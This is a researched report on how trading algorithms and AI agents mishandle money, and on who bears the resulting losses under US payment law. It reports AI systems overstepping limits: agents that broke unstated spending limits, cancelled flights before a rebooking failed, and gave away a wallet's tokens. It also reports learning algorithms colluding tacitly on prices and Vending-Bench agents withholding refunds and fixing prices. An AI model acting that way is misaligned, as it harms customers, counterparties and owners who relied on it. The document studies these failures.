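Volume is a reasonable guide on a normal day, because heavy trading usually means there are many buyers. In a panic, it can mean traders are passing the same contracts around. Suppose 20,000 contracts change hands in one minute and the algorithm's target for the next is to sell 1,800. If panic raises volume to 60,000, the target rises to 5,400, even if the price has dropped and nobody wants to hold the contracts. The algorithm's own sales can also add to the volume that sets its next target.

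Posner writes that a sale of this size, 75,000 contracts, would normally take about five hours, but that this one took 20 minutes. That is an average of 3,750 contracts a minute, worth about $205 million, instead of 250.

Share indices, already down more than 4% that day, fell another 5–6% within minutes, according to the report's summary reproduced in *Flash Crash report released* (2010). In some shares, the remaining orders were so far from any sensible price that trades went through at a penny or at $100,000. The staff report also describes thin trading and high volatility before the sale began, so the order may have pushed an already unstable market into a crash. Even so, the instruction was underspecified because it omitted the price at which selling would stop making sense.

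Citigroup had made a smaller mistake of the same kind in 2018. A client wanted matching orders to buy and sell the same shares at the closing price. Staff sent an order to buy 2 million shares with no price limit, but noticed too late that the exchange had rejected the order to sell. The purchase pushed up the closing price, the shares fell back the next morning, and Citigroup lost $2.7 million. It then required a senior manager to approve any order without a price limit.

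### Why a proxy goal can turn against its owner

The algorithm's target, 9% of volume, was a proxy for the fund's goal of reducing its risk at a tolerable price.

In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) argue that such gaps are normal and compare them with gaps in contracts. The parties to a seemingly complete contract, such as one to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200, presumably did not mean to require delivery after a hurricane destroyed the crop, or payment for rotten peas. People leave such terms out because they cannot foresee everything, drafting costs money, or a court could not verify whether the condition had been met. Sometimes they plan to renegotiate once they know more. Designers leave things out of an AI system's goal for similar reasons.

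The comparison with contracts is imperfect because courts, custom and common sense supply many of a contract's missing terms. A human broker told to sell at 9% of volume would probably have called the client when prices collapsed. A program has no such background unless someone builds it in, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield propose research on how to do that. They also note that human agents have their own interests, whereas an AI system and its designer in principle share a goal. But if the stated goal differs from the intended one, the system and its designer can end up working against each other.

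Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, work out mathematically when an incomplete goal becomes harmful. Their model makes four main assumptions:

- The owner values several things and would like more of each.
- Resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one thing means less of another.
- The system's goal counts only some of the things the owner values.
- The system keeps raising its score as far as the resources allow, and nothing else connects it to the owner's wishes.

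The model's original example is a service that recommends online content, but the same formulas work for a shop. Suppose the owner values revenue, profit margin, customer service and reputation. Each gets a score of zero or more, and the shop's true value is the sum of the four scores. Because money and staff time are limited, the squares of the scores cannot add up to more than 100, so each extra point on one score uses up more of that limit than the last. The owner tells a pricing system to maximise revenue plus margin.

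| Stage | Revenue | Margin | Service | Reputation | System's score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Halfway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Late | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| End | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The owner gains up to the halfway point because the shop had been spending too much on service and earning too little. After that, the system's score keeps rising while the true value falls, and by the end the owner is worse off than at the start. In the last step, the system gains 0.14 points on its score by giving up 2 points of service and reputation. An owner who watched only revenue and margin would see steady improvement.

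The paper proves that if such a system settles at a final state, everything left out of its goal will be at its minimum. In the table this minimum is zero, so the loss is limited. The main theorem covers cases where an omitted item can fall much further. If pushing far enough in any direction becomes impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted item can fall far enough, then any fixed, incomplete goal eventually leaves the owner below any given level. A customer's savings fit this case better than the shop's reputation score does, because a system that can borrow in the customer's name can push them below zero.

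The word "eventually" limits what the theorem proves. The theorem assumes a system that never stops optimising, and it doesn't show whether a particular trading or pricing program has passed its own halfway point. Many never will, because they have limited power or someone switches them off. But the result does undermine the common inference that if a system has improved results so far, more of the same will improve them further.

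Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell study two remedies. One is to forbid the system to change anything outside its goal. This is safe in the model, but in the shop it would prevent any gain in revenue, since the gains had to come from cutting back on service. It is also hard to apply when nobody can list everything that matters. The other remedy is to update the goal regularly so that it covers whatever the owner currently cares about most. In the shop, the owner would have to step in around the halfway point. Regular updates work in the model only if the system wastes no resources and changes things slowly enough for people to react. Knight's router lost $10 million a minute, so it would fail the second condition.

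### Collusion without an agreement

If a trading system's goal is its own profit, that goal leaves out fair prices for everyone else, among other things. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, tested what such systems learn to do by simulating a market in which learning algorithms replace several traders who have private information about an asset's value. According to slides by Yang (2025), who discussed the paper at a workshop, the algorithms used Q-learning and played the same trading game repeatedly until their behaviour settled. A Q-learning program estimates how well each action works in each situation, tries actions out, and corrects its estimates from the results.

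The algorithms traded too cautiously on the information they had, and so earned more than competing traders would. They did this without any agreement, communication or intent.

A simplified example shows why caution pays. Suppose two traders know that a share priced at $88 is really worth $100. Every 1,000 shares they buy between them raises the price by $1, and both pay the final price for all their shares. If they compete, each buys 4,000 shares, the price rises to $96 and each makes 4,000 × $4 = $16,000. If each buys only 3,000, the price stops at $94 and each makes 3,000 × $6 = $18,000. The extra profit comes from whoever sold to them too cheaply. The price is also less accurate, ending up $6 below the true value instead of $4.

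Caution is hard to sustain, because a trader can make $20,250 by buying 4,500 shares while the other sticks to 3,000. Dou and colleagues found two ways the algorithms sustained it anyway.

In some markets, the automated traders learned to punish aggressive trading. If the price moves too far, which suggests that someone has traded more aggressively, they trade aggressively too, and everyone's profit falls. This requires a market where random trading by others does not drown out the signal and many investors pay little attention to information.

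In other markets the same result came from a flaw in learning. Suppose large orders pay better on average, but a few early ones lose money through bad luck. The algorithm lowers its estimate for large orders and stops trying them, so it never collects the data that would correct the estimate. If all the traders learn this way, they all trade too little. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) calls this "artificial stupidity" and notes that it persists even in efficient markets. A regulator would find the same learning flaw in each program but no secret agreement between them.

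Some critics reject the word "collusion". Brown (2025), in *Wharton’s Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, asks how there can be a secret agreement without an agreement, or wrongdoing without intent. This is a fair point about blame and may matter in court, but it does not affect the finding about harm, because the people on the other side of the trades lose the same money whatever the behaviour is called.

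The limits of the simulation are a bigger problem. *Market efficiency, informational asymmetry and pseudo-collusion of adaptively learning agents* (2024) points out that the study's market makers, the firms that quote prices to everyone else, followed a fixed rule. In real markets, many traders quote prices strategically, and they might learn to exploit overcautious rivals. Real markets also change, whereas the algorithms learned a stable game. For now, Gong expects AI agents in finance to work mainly under human supervision, and a supervisor could notice or override a pattern of trading.

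However, the result extends beyond one program and one kind of market. Earlier researchers found that Q-learning programs that price goods also learn to keep prices above the competitive level and to punish price cuts. *Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms* (2023) describes newer learning methods that reach such prices after much shorter training, which weakens the objection that no real firm would train an algorithm for as long as Q-learning requires. Many firms may also come to rely on the same underlying model. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* warns that a market can absorb the mistakes of many independent traders but may not cope if all traders make the same mistake.

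Language-model agents can reach similar results. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in business settings, runs Vending-Bench, a simulation in which an agent manages a vending-machine business. In runs in 2026, agents told to maximise their bank balance withheld refunds from customers or fixed prices. Both follow easily from the goal. A $3 refund always lowers the balance by $3, while annoying a customer lowers it only if sales fall later. If the simulated customers keep buying regardless, refusing refunds leaves the agent with a higher balance.

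This is also the main reason for caution about the result. A simulated business has no regulators or real customers, and an agent might behave differently if it had either. But the runs resemble an ordinary owner's likely use of an agent more closely than the Q-learning study does, because the goal came as a plain instruction. Agents of this kind can also write to one another, and if they agree on a price in writing, Brown's objection is much weaker.

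### The market access rule and the penalties

US regulators already had a rule for faults like Knight's. The SEC adopted the market access rule in November 2010, and most firms had to comply from July 2011. It applies to brokers with direct access to an exchange and treats them as gatekeepers. Among other things, a broker must:

- block orders that would take a customer, or the broker itself, past a credit or capital limit set in advance;
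- block orders that look wrong because of their price or size, or because they duplicate earlier ones;
- review its controls regularly, and have its chief executive certify every year that they comply.

The rule also covers customers who direct their own trading through the broker's access. The broker therefore cannot leave the checks to them, even if their orders come from software, which may now include an AI agent.

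Knight broke the rule in several ways. It had no control that compared the orders leaving its router with the orders coming in, which would have shown 212 orders turning into millions. Its capital limits were not connected to anything that could stop an order. In March 2012 its chief executive certified only that Knight had "processes" to comply, which the SEC ruled was not enough. Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks accidentally used test data to quote real prices and lost nearly $7.5 million. It fixed that fault without checking whether its other systems could send out wrong orders.

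Knight agreed to pay $12 million without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC (2013) described the settlement as the first enforcement action under the rule. The penalty was less than 3% of what the error had cost the firm. The losses had pushed Knight to the edge of bankruptcy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013), and its parent company merged with another trading firm in July 2013.

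In the UK, the Financial Conduct Authority fined Citigroup's broker £27.8 million and the Prudential Regulation Authority fined it £33.9 million, a total of £61.6 million after a 30% discount for settling. The total was larger than the $48 million trading loss, partly because the regulators were punishing more than that morning's trading. The Prudential Regulation Authority's case covered four years, during which it repeatedly told the firm that its trading controls were poor. According to 11KBW (2024), the chambers of a barrister who advised the authority, the case was its first enforcement action under its algorithmic trading rules.

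In both cases the regulators penalised the firm for its controls, regardless of whether a technician or a trader made the original mistake. That approach suits errors that produce too many orders or orders that are too large. It might not have stopped the 2010 sale, which the seller intended and could presumably afford. It would also do little to stop the colluding algorithms, because a trader that buys 3,000 shares when competition would lead it to buy 4,000 is further below every size limit than an honest competitor.

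## How do AI agents misread instructions about money?

Knight Capital's router and the selling algorithm of 2010 followed instructions that specialists had set in advance. An AI agent takes instructions in ordinary words from whoever is typing, and has to fill in whatever they leave out. Most of the evidence on how agents do this comes from simulations that researchers published in 2026. Nobody lost money in those simulations, but a few agents have also handled real money in public.

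### One fund, five correct returns

"What are the returns of HDFC Flexi Cap Fund?" sounds like a question with one answer. For this Indian mutual fund, Yadav and colleagues worked out five, all correct, from public price records up to 30 September 2026:

| How the investor holds the fund | Period | Return a year |
|---|---|---|
| Regular plan, one payment in | 3 years | 13.97% |
| Direct plan, one payment in | 3 years | 14.72% |
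| Regular plan, with regular payouts | 3 years | 15.12% |
| Direct plan, Rs 5,000 paid in each month | 5 years | 13.66% |
| Direct plan, one payment in | 5 years | 15.67% |

Both plans hold the same investments, but the Regular plan returns less because people buy it through a distributor, whose commission comes out of the fund. On Rs 1 million over three years, the gap is about Rs 29,300. The payout investor has the highest three-year return but ends up with Rs 144.1 for every Rs 100 invested, against Rs 147.9 in the same plan without payouts. This happens because the return formula gives more weight to money received early, although that money stops growing in the fund.

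Answering "14.72%" without naming the plan is frame collapse, and the figure may describe somebody else's investment.

### What fills the gap

In the first of three studies, Yadav and colleagues asked models 22 questions about funds, each in three wordings, and supplied data as the output of a lookup tool. The tool returned either a single figure, with a field name that left unclear exactly what it measured, or every candidate figure, clearly labelled. For 14 of the questions, the single figure was not the quantity the user had asked for. On those questions, three models (GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3.8 27B) got 96 of 126 answers wrong with the single figure and 7 of 126 wrong with the labelled ones. Their responses almost never included a clarifying question.

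For example, the researchers asked GPT-4.1 for the net inflow into equity funds, meaning the money investors put in minus the money they took out. The tool returned a field called "growth" with the value 84,955, and GPT-4.1's answer was Rs 84,955 crore (a crore is 10 million). But the field measured the month's change in the funds' total assets, which includes market gains. The true net inflow was Rs 29,329 crore, about a third as much.

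Such an error can reverse a conclusion. All nine answers to another question wrongly said that funds investing in large companies had beaten the Nifty 50, an index of large Indian companies. The answers compared the funds' 8.2% return with a 7.6% return for the index that left out dividends. With dividends, the index returned 8.9%.

The test was somewhat hard on the models because a tool's reply normally does answer the question, and the prompt told the models to use any data they received. However, removing that instruction did not reduce the false labels. For three small models, clearer field names cut false labels from 42 to 10 of 54 answers when the record concerned a different company, fund or method. They made almost no difference (59 to 57 of 72 answers) when the figure was closely related to the one requested, such as asset change instead of net inflow. The models used the user's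 term for the figure even when the record contradicted it.

The researchers repeated the test on five more models. Four of them each gave 99 to 113 wrong answers out of 126. The fifth, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, gave 38 wrong answers, and in most of its other answers it pointed out the gap or asked a question.

The second study gave eleven current models real price records for ten funds, with both plans labelled. Most models listed both returns, usually in the order of the table's columns. Of the 145 answers that showed both plans, 130 put the first column's plan first, and swapping the columns reversed the order in 61 of 84 matched pairs. This is a mild fault, since the user can see both figures. The study did not test whether people act on the first one.

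Some models also missed information in the question itself. One investor wrote "I have been investing... since 2021", which suggests regular payments. The researchers' two AI extractors agreed on 81 answers that did not say how the money was invested, and in all 81 the model had assumed a single payment.

### A fact about the investor

The third study came closest to a real transaction. An agent could look up an investor's profile, holdings and fund prices, and had to say how much money a sale would bring in. In one case the investor was an Indian living abroad, who had put Rs 500,000 into a bond fund and made a gain of Rs 52,835. For a non-resident, the fund must withhold 30% of the gain, plus a levy of 4% on that tax:

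Rs 52,835 × 30% × 1.04 = Rs 16,484

The investor would therefore receive about Rs 536,350. An agent that overlooks the investor's residency would quote Rs 552,835, about $190 too much. Someone who had promised that amount to a landlord would not have enough to pay it.

Yadav and colleagues ran most of these tests on Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-4.1, which they chose because both had failed in trial runs. Gemini 3.1 Pro looked up the decisive fact about the investor in 1 of 10 runs when a tool's description only mentioned it. When the interface required the fact as an input or listed it on a short checklist, the model looked it up in all 10 runs and answered correctly.

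With a checklist, GPT-4.1 fetched the decisive fact in all 10 runs but got none of the answers right. In the non-resident case, it could state the 30% rate when asked, yet it kept quoting the amount before tax. In a second case, about a resident's tax on share gains, it applied a rule that India had replaced in July 2024. Supplying the current rule fixed that error.

Two newer agents, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash, did not have these problems. They looked up the fact without a reminder and answered correctly in all 20 runs.

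The researchers caution that their three studies show how such errors arise, not how often they occur. The first used illustrative figures, and the third used models known to fail. Nobody measured how often real customers leave out their plan, tax status or method of investing. An AI model also graded the first study's answers, although a person with finance training rechecked 50 and mostly agreed. The result of 96 out of 126 therefore does not mean that financial assistants are wrong three-quarters of the time.

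### Why checking the data does not help much

A second model that only compares an answer with its source will miss frame collapse, because the number does appear in the source. To test what else such a judge needs, Yadav and colleagues had GPT-6.1 Sol assess the first study's answers, 44 of which attached a false label to a figure. The judge identified only 17 of the 44 when it was given the data and told what the user meant, but 40 when the researchers added a plain description of what each field measured. It did equally well without being told what the user meant, information that a judge in a real product would not have.

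The descriptions did not solve the other half of the problem, which is that an agent may silently choose one reading of a vague question. Suppose a user asks for "the return" and gets the Direct plan's figure with no mention of the plan. The answer fits the question as asked, so there is no false label to find. The judge passed 42 of 52 such answers. It also rejected 17 of 61 acceptable answers, so a firm that used it to block bad answers would also block more than a quarter of the good ones.

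The researchers also tried to prevent the errors by prompting a small model, gpt-oss-20b, to state what the question asked for and what each field measured before answering. Wrong answers fell from 38 to 9 out of 53, but mostly because the model asked the user a question 33 times instead of once. Its plainly correct answers fell from 11 to none. When the data were fully labelled and no question was needed, it still asked one in 21 of 53 cases. Asking every time would have scored better on the unclear records, so the prompt had not enabled the model to distinguish cases that needed a question from those that didn't.

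### When "around 300" means "at most 300"

Shopping instructions contain similar gaps. *ComboShoppingBench* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Chinese retailer JD.com, tested agents on 291 simulated shopping tasks. Each task required a set of items that work together, such as a phone with accessories that fit it or a meal for a group. The agent had to search a fixed catalogue, choose the items, apply the best legal combination of coupons and meet a budget.

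The best of 22 set-ups, GPT-5.5 with extended reasoning, succeeded in 61.2% of tasks. A response succeeded only if it passed four tests: suitable items, correct coupons and budget, a clear explanation, and accurate prices. GPT-5.5 passed each test at least 83% of the time, but its overall score was lower because different responses failed different tests.

The same thing happens inside a single test. A typical task had about ten requirements for the items alone. If an agent misses each requirement 5% of the time, and the misses are independent, its chance of meeting all ten is:

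0.95 × 0.95 × ... (ten times) = about 60%

An agent can therefore look careful on every detail and still get four baskets in ten wrong.

Li and colleagues suggest that agents often read a budget of "around" some amount as a ceiling. The researchers stated some budgets as an upper limit, some as a range and some as "around" an amount, which they treated as roughly 15% either way, with some rounding, so "around 300 yuan" meant 250 to 350. Across all the set-ups, agents met 85% of the upper limits and 87% of the ranges, but only 49% of the "around" budgets. They spent too little in 36% of the "around" tasks, much more often than they spent too much.

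This explanation is persuasive because a fixed random procedure assigned each task its wording, and the same method set the limits for both the range and "around" tasks. Agents could evidently land inside a range when they saw both ends of it, so the fall from 87% to 49% probably comes from the wording.

Whether the misreading harms anyone is less clear. The 15% tolerance is based on a survey of 35 people, who gave the lowest and highest payments they would still call "about" the stated amount. The median answers were 17% below and 13% above it. The survey measured how people understand the words, not whether they would mind paying less. Many shoppers would be happy to get everything they wanted for 240 yuan. Underspending does more damage when the amount is the purpose, for example when someone asks an agent to pay off around $300 of credit card debt each month.

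### How much do incomplete instructions cost?

Three other benchmarks compare how agents perform with complete and incomplete instructions. Few of the tasks are financial, so the results are better evidence of how agents handle missing information than of how they handle payments.

In *LHAW*, a study from the data company Scale AI, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) deleted one or two pieces of information from tasks that agents could otherwise do, producing 285 incomplete versions. The tasks included software repairs, tasks using a range of online tools, and work in a simulated company whose departments include finance. On the online-tool tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 100% with the full instruction and 47% with information removed. Its score rose to 78% when it could ask a simulated user who knew the missing information. The other four models followed much the same pattern.

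The researchers chose half of the online-tool versions because agents always failed them without the missing information, so the fall is larger than it would be for ordinary incomplete requests. The scoring has the opposite effect, because it counts a task as done if any of three attempts succeeded, while a person transferring money for a house usually gets one.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AM-BENCH*, tested five models in each of four harnesses. A harness is the software that runs a model as an agent, giving it tools and keeping track of its work. The 48 tasks are computer work such as setting file permissions, transcribing audio and compiling a sales report. The researchers removed or blurred one of three things: the goal, the background information, or the limits on what the agent may do. Over 20,160 runs, the average results were:

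| What was unclear | Finished the task | Finished within the limits |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0% | 76.5% |
| Goal vague | 25.9% | 25.0% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 12.5% |
| Background vague | 30.4% | 27.8% |
| Background missing | 21.0% | 19.4% |
| Limits vague | 72.3% | 33.7% |
| Limits missing | 77.5% | 0.0% |

The last two rows matter most for money. When the goal was unclear, agents often failed to finish, which a user would notice. When the limits were unclear, they finished about as often as before but broke the rules. The zero in the last row is partly unfair, since an agent can't obey a rule that nobody has told it. But the same thing can happen when an owner forgets to mention a $100 spending limit, and the owner will then see a completed purchase with no sign that anything went wrong.

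The third benchmark tests whether an agent can fill the gap by asking questions. In *Beyond expert users*, Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026) argue that people often cannot answer an agent's questions because they do not know enough to have a preference. A first-time buyer of hiking boots may never have thought about how deep the tread should be. In a small study of 25 people shopping for a sweater, every participant needed examples or an explanation before answering at least one question.

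The researchers then built simulated shoppers who behave this way and had agents recommend clothes, films and books to them. When given all the shopper's preferences at the start, Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the right item 94.3% of the time. After a conversation of up to five turns, the shopper chose the right item only 27.6% of the time. No model exceeded 56% in any of the three categories. The agents asked many questions and showed examples, but they hardly ever explained anything technical. A fifth of GPT-5.2's questions asked the shopper to confirm what they had already said.

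These scores are harsh because each shopper had exactly one right item, and an equally good sweater counted as a failure. Clothing was the only category that resembled ordinary shopping for goods, and nobody bought anything. Still, the same problem arises with the mutual fund. An investor who has never heard of Direct and Regular plans cannot say which one he holds, so asking him will not produce the right return unless the agent also explains the difference or looks it up.

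### Do agents ask before they act?

How often agents question the user depends heavily on the model, the task and the prompt. In the online-tool tasks, Pu and colleagues gave agents a tool for asking the user questions. GPT-5.2 used it in 97% of runs and Gemini 3 Flash in 50%. In the software repairs, GPT-5.2 asked in 81% of runs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 11%, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. When the prompt described the user as very busy, Sonnet 4.5 asked fewer than half as many questions as when the user was waiting to help, and it completed less of the work.

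Agents asked questions less often in the runs by Huang and colleagues. They asked in roughly 9% to 11% of runs on incomplete tasks with three of the four harnesses, and in about 27% with the fourth. The researchers estimated that if every question had received a full answer, success would have risen from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal was missing, but only from zero to 3.2% when limits were missing. Agents seldom asked what they were forbidden to do, perhaps because nothing in the task stopped them from continuing.

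Neither study isolates actions that cannot be undone. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) come closer in *AGENTABSTAIN*, which tests whether an agent stops when it should. They built 263 pairs of tasks in 42 simulated environments. One task in each pair is sound, and the agent should carry it out. The other is identical except for one change that makes going ahead wrong, such as a missing detail, a failed tool or two contradictory records, and the agent should refuse or ask. The agent scores only if it gets both tasks right, so one that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

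Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest of the 17 models, at 59.5%, and 13 scored below 50%. An agent could fail either by acting when it should have stopped or by stopping when it should have acted. The tasks cover many kinds of office work, and about half are only requests for information, so the scores do not measure how often agents make payment errors. Models that did well on ordinary tasks were not much better at stopping at the right times.

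Liu and colleagues also found that some agents detected the problem too late. A user asks an agent to cancel a flight and book a window seat on the next one. The agent cancels the flight, finds no suitable seat, and reports that it could not complete the request. The report looks like a sensible refusal, but the traveller now has no ticket. An agent told to replace an insurance policy with a cheaper one could leave a household uninsured in the same way. Reading only the agent's reply would miss this failure, so the researchers also checked its actions.

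The evidence suggests that agents do not reliably ask before taking irreversible actions, although no study in this group has measured this for bank transfers.

### Agents with real money

Lobstar Wilde was an AI agent with a social media account and its own cryptocurrency wallet. In February 2026 a stranger online asked it for a small sum, and it sent him its entire holding of a token, worth hundreds of thousands of dollars on paper. Cryptocurrency transfers generally cannot be reversed.

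The agent's builder, Nik Pash, said that a technical fault had forced a restart, and that the agent then lost its record of already holding a large allocation of the token. It treated the wallet's whole balance as an amount it could give away. If this is right, the case resembles the fund experiments, because the balance was correct but the agent misinterpreted what it measured. However, this explanation comes from the person who built the system, and outsiders cannot easily confirm why the agent chose that amount.

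Project Vend was a more deliberate test. In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs let a Claude model run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, with the aim of making a profit. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose stock, set prices and dealt with customers over the office messaging system. It lost money. It sold metal cubes below cost and gave discounts to almost anyone who asked. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that sold online for $15, it only promised to keep the request in mind.

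The instruction to make a profit was clear enough, but Anthropic suspected that the model's training as a helpful assistant had made it too willing to do what customers wanted at the owner's expense. This problem differs from filling a gap in an instruction, and a more detailed goal might not have fixed it.

In a second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, the shop used newer Claude models, better tools for tracking stock and costs, and a second agent as manager. The weeks of losses largely disappeared. Anthropic attributed much of the improvement to making the agent follow procedures, such as looking up costs and delivery times before quoting a price. The agents were still easy to lead astray. They were ready to agree to a contract to buy onions months later at a fixed price, until an employee pointed out that US law bans trading in onion futures.

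The shop's customers were mostly Anthropic staff, many of whom enjoyed trying to trick the agent. Project Vend is therefore useful for finding weaknesses, but it is a poor guide to how an agent would do with ordinary customers. The models, tools and procedures also changed together, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the newer models.

Neither case tells us how often agents fail. A failure rate needs two numbers:

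failure rate = harmful misreadings ÷ instructions carried out

News reports describe a few cases in which AI agents misread instructions about money, but they don't show how many payments agents handle in total, so they can't establish an error rate. Ten serious errors made public in a year would be one in a thousand if agents handled 10,000 payments, but one in a million if they handled 10 million. The number of errors is also uncertain. A large loss on a public blockchain gets attention because anyone can see it, while a customer whose agent bought the wrong fund may never find out. Companies also have little reason to publicize mistakes they quietly refunded.

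### Are newer models better?

Yadav and colleagues provide the best evidence of progress. When the tool returned one unclear figure, GPT-6.1 Sol made fewer than half as many errors as the three older models. It flagged the gap or asked about it in 88 of 126 answers, compared with 18 for the older models. In the second study, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 named the missing plan or method in every answer on which the researchers' two extractors agreed, but the extractors were the same two models. The shopping and stopping benchmarks tested models that their makers have since replaced, so the scores may understate what current agents can do.

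A newer model was not always more accurate. Gemini 3.8 Flash, a current model, was wrong in 99 of the 126 answers with one unclear figure, slightly more than the older group's 96. The same model made no errors in the third study. An agent that looks up a customer's tax status without being told to may still misread a field name, so a good result in one kind of task is weak evidence of how it will do in another.

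GPT-6.1 Sol was wrong in 30% of those 126 answers. Even when the user worded the question precisely, and so had done nothing wrong, it attached a false label in 10 of 42 answers.

Huang and colleagues found a similar gap between general ability and handling incomplete instructions. Of the five models they tested, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna were the most successful when instructions were complete but came fourth and fifth when something was missing or vague. A bank that chose an agent by its score on clear tasks could therefore pick one of the worse performers for customers' vague or incomplete requests.

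An agent can also ask too many questions. In the tests by Pu and colleagues, GPT-5.2 asked the most questions and often gained the most overall, but a grading model judged that it had asked too much in 38% of the runs in which it asked anything. Users who tire of needless questions may tell the agent to stop asking, and would then lose the benefit.

GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash made no errors in 20 runs on the two tax cases, but Yadav and colleagues calculate that this is still compatible with a true failure rate of up to 16% on those cases. At that rate, an agent that pays the rent every month would make about two wrong payments a year.

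## Who bears the loss when an AI agent spends or moves money wrongly?

A shopper tells her AI agent to find a shirt for less than $30, but not to buy it. The agent finds one for $28 and orders it anyway. Luitel (2026) uses an example like this in *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* to show why such disputes are hard to settle. The shop has a record of an order from her account, the payment service has a record of the charge, and the company that supplies the agent has her instruction not to buy. All three records can be accurate, but none connects the charge to the task she set.

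In the US, her chance of getting the $28 back depends mostly on how the agent paid. Debit cards, credit cards and wire transfers each have their own rules, and in a brokerage account her contract with the broker mostly determines who bears the loss. Lawmakers wrote the rules with people in mind, such as thieves, relatives and employees, and it is unclear how well those rules fit software.

### The shirt on a debit card

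Suppose the shopper had saved her debit card with the agent for other purchases. The $28 leaves her bank account almost at once, so she bears the loss at first. If she reports the charge as an error, the bank generally has ten business days to investigate, and it must usually return the money provisionally if it needs longer.

The Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 applies, along with Regulation E, the federal rules that implement it. Under Regulation E, a transfer is unauthorised if someone other than the customer made it without actual authority and the customer got no benefit from it. The shopper's payment seems to meet this test, because she told the agent not to buy and can send the shirt back.

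However, Regulation E makes an exception when the customer has given someone an "access device", such as her card or login details. That person's transfers do not count as unauthorised until she tells the bank that the permission has ended. The official commentary gives the example of a relative or co-worker who exceeds their permission to make transfers. The customer then bears the whole loss.

If the exception does not apply, the law caps what she can lose. *Agentic AI Payments* (2026), a paper from the Consumer Bankers Association, a trade body for US retail banks, gives the cap as $50 if she reports the payment within two days of discovering it, and $500 if she reports it later but within 60 days. After that there is no cap. Even the lowest cap is more than the shirt cost, so federal law alone might not get her anything back. Under the card networks' own rules, however, cardholders owe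 nothing for unauthorised payments.

The bank, not the customer, has to prove that the payment was authorised. But the bank can show that she gave the agent her card, which may be enough.

### Two readings of "unauthorised"

The law firm Goodwin considers the question of whether the customer or the bank bears the loss "largely settled". Its *Authorizing Agentic Payments* says that customers who share their login or card details are responsible for whatever the recipient does with them, whether the recipient is a person or software. The bank is responsible only if the customer had already told it that the permission had ended, or if it failed to follow its own security procedures. On this reading, an agent's failure to follow an instruction such as "do not buy" is a matter between the shopper and the company behind the agent. This has a practical advantage. The bank never sees the instruction,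 so if a customer could undo a payment by saying she had told her agent something different, the bank would have little means of checking.

On the opposite reading, the exception covers people who exceed a permission to pay, whereas the shopper only gave the agent permission to look. Her case would be strongest if she had never let the agent buy anything, but it is weaker here because the agent already had her card for other purchases. If the agent connected through a token, a digital pass that she had approved weeks earlier, and never held her card number or password, she could also argue that she never handed over an access device. Finally, she could argue that the exception applies only to a "person", which software is not. This may not help her much, because the company that runs the software does count as a person.

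The Consumer Bankers Association leaves open whether a customer who gives an agent access to her account has provided an access device at all, and what follows if the agent exceeds its authority. Its members would gain from Goodwin's reading, which makes its doubts more credible. Goodwin's reading fits the rule's wording well when a customer gives an agent her banking password and a general permission to pay bills, but it is harder to apply to the shirt. *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* (Hill, 2026) reports that financial services attorneys think the growing use of agents could test consumer protection law and lead to litigation.

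Under Goodwin's reading, a customer may, oddly, have a better claim to a refund if a criminal breaks into her agent's provider than if the agent misreads her request. The exception does not apply when someone obtains the access device through fraud or robbery. MundoNow's *Agentes de IA en cuentas bancarias* (2026) reports the CFPB's view that a transfer can be unauthorised if the person who made it stole the customer's credentials by attacking a third party.

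The Electronic Fund Transfer Act bars any agreement that waives a consumer's rights under it, so a bank's contract cannot remove a right to a refund under Regulation E by declaring every agent payment authorised. But if Goodwin is right, Regulation E gives consumers no right to a refund in these cases, and such a term would only restate existing law.

### The shirt on a credit card

The shopper is better off if the agent used her credit card. The card issuer pays the shop, and she can normally withhold the disputed amount while the issuer investigates. The Truth in Lending Act and Regulation Z, which implements it, limit her liability for unauthorised use to $50 or the amount of the payment, whichever is lower. The issuer must prove that the payment was authorised.

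Regulation Z uses a broader idea of authority than Regulation E's basic test. A payment counts as authorised if the person who made it had actual, implied or apparent authority:

- Actual authority is the permission that the shopper really gave. Here she gave none.
- Implied authority covers whatever a task reasonably needs, so it can hardly include something she expressly forbade.
- Apparent authority depends on what her own conduct led others to believe. The shop received valid card details that she had deliberately given to the agent, and it could not see her instruction.

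Goodwin thinks this standard arguably covers an agent that goes beyond its limits, while the Consumer Bankers Association calls the point unclear at best.

The shopper must also avoid benefiting from the purchase. The Consumer Bankers Association cites a 2001 Connecticut case in which a cardholder accepted $25 a month to let someone else use his account. The court rejected his claim of unauthorised use because he had benefited. If the shopper keeps the shirt and wears it, her claim may fail for the same reason.

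She can also dispute the charge without settling whether the agent had authority to make it, so what she told the agent matters much less. Regulation Z lets cardholders dispute a charge for goods that they did not accept or that the seller did not deliver as agreed. She would need to show that she refused or returned the parcel, and she must normally write to the issuer within 60 days of the statement.

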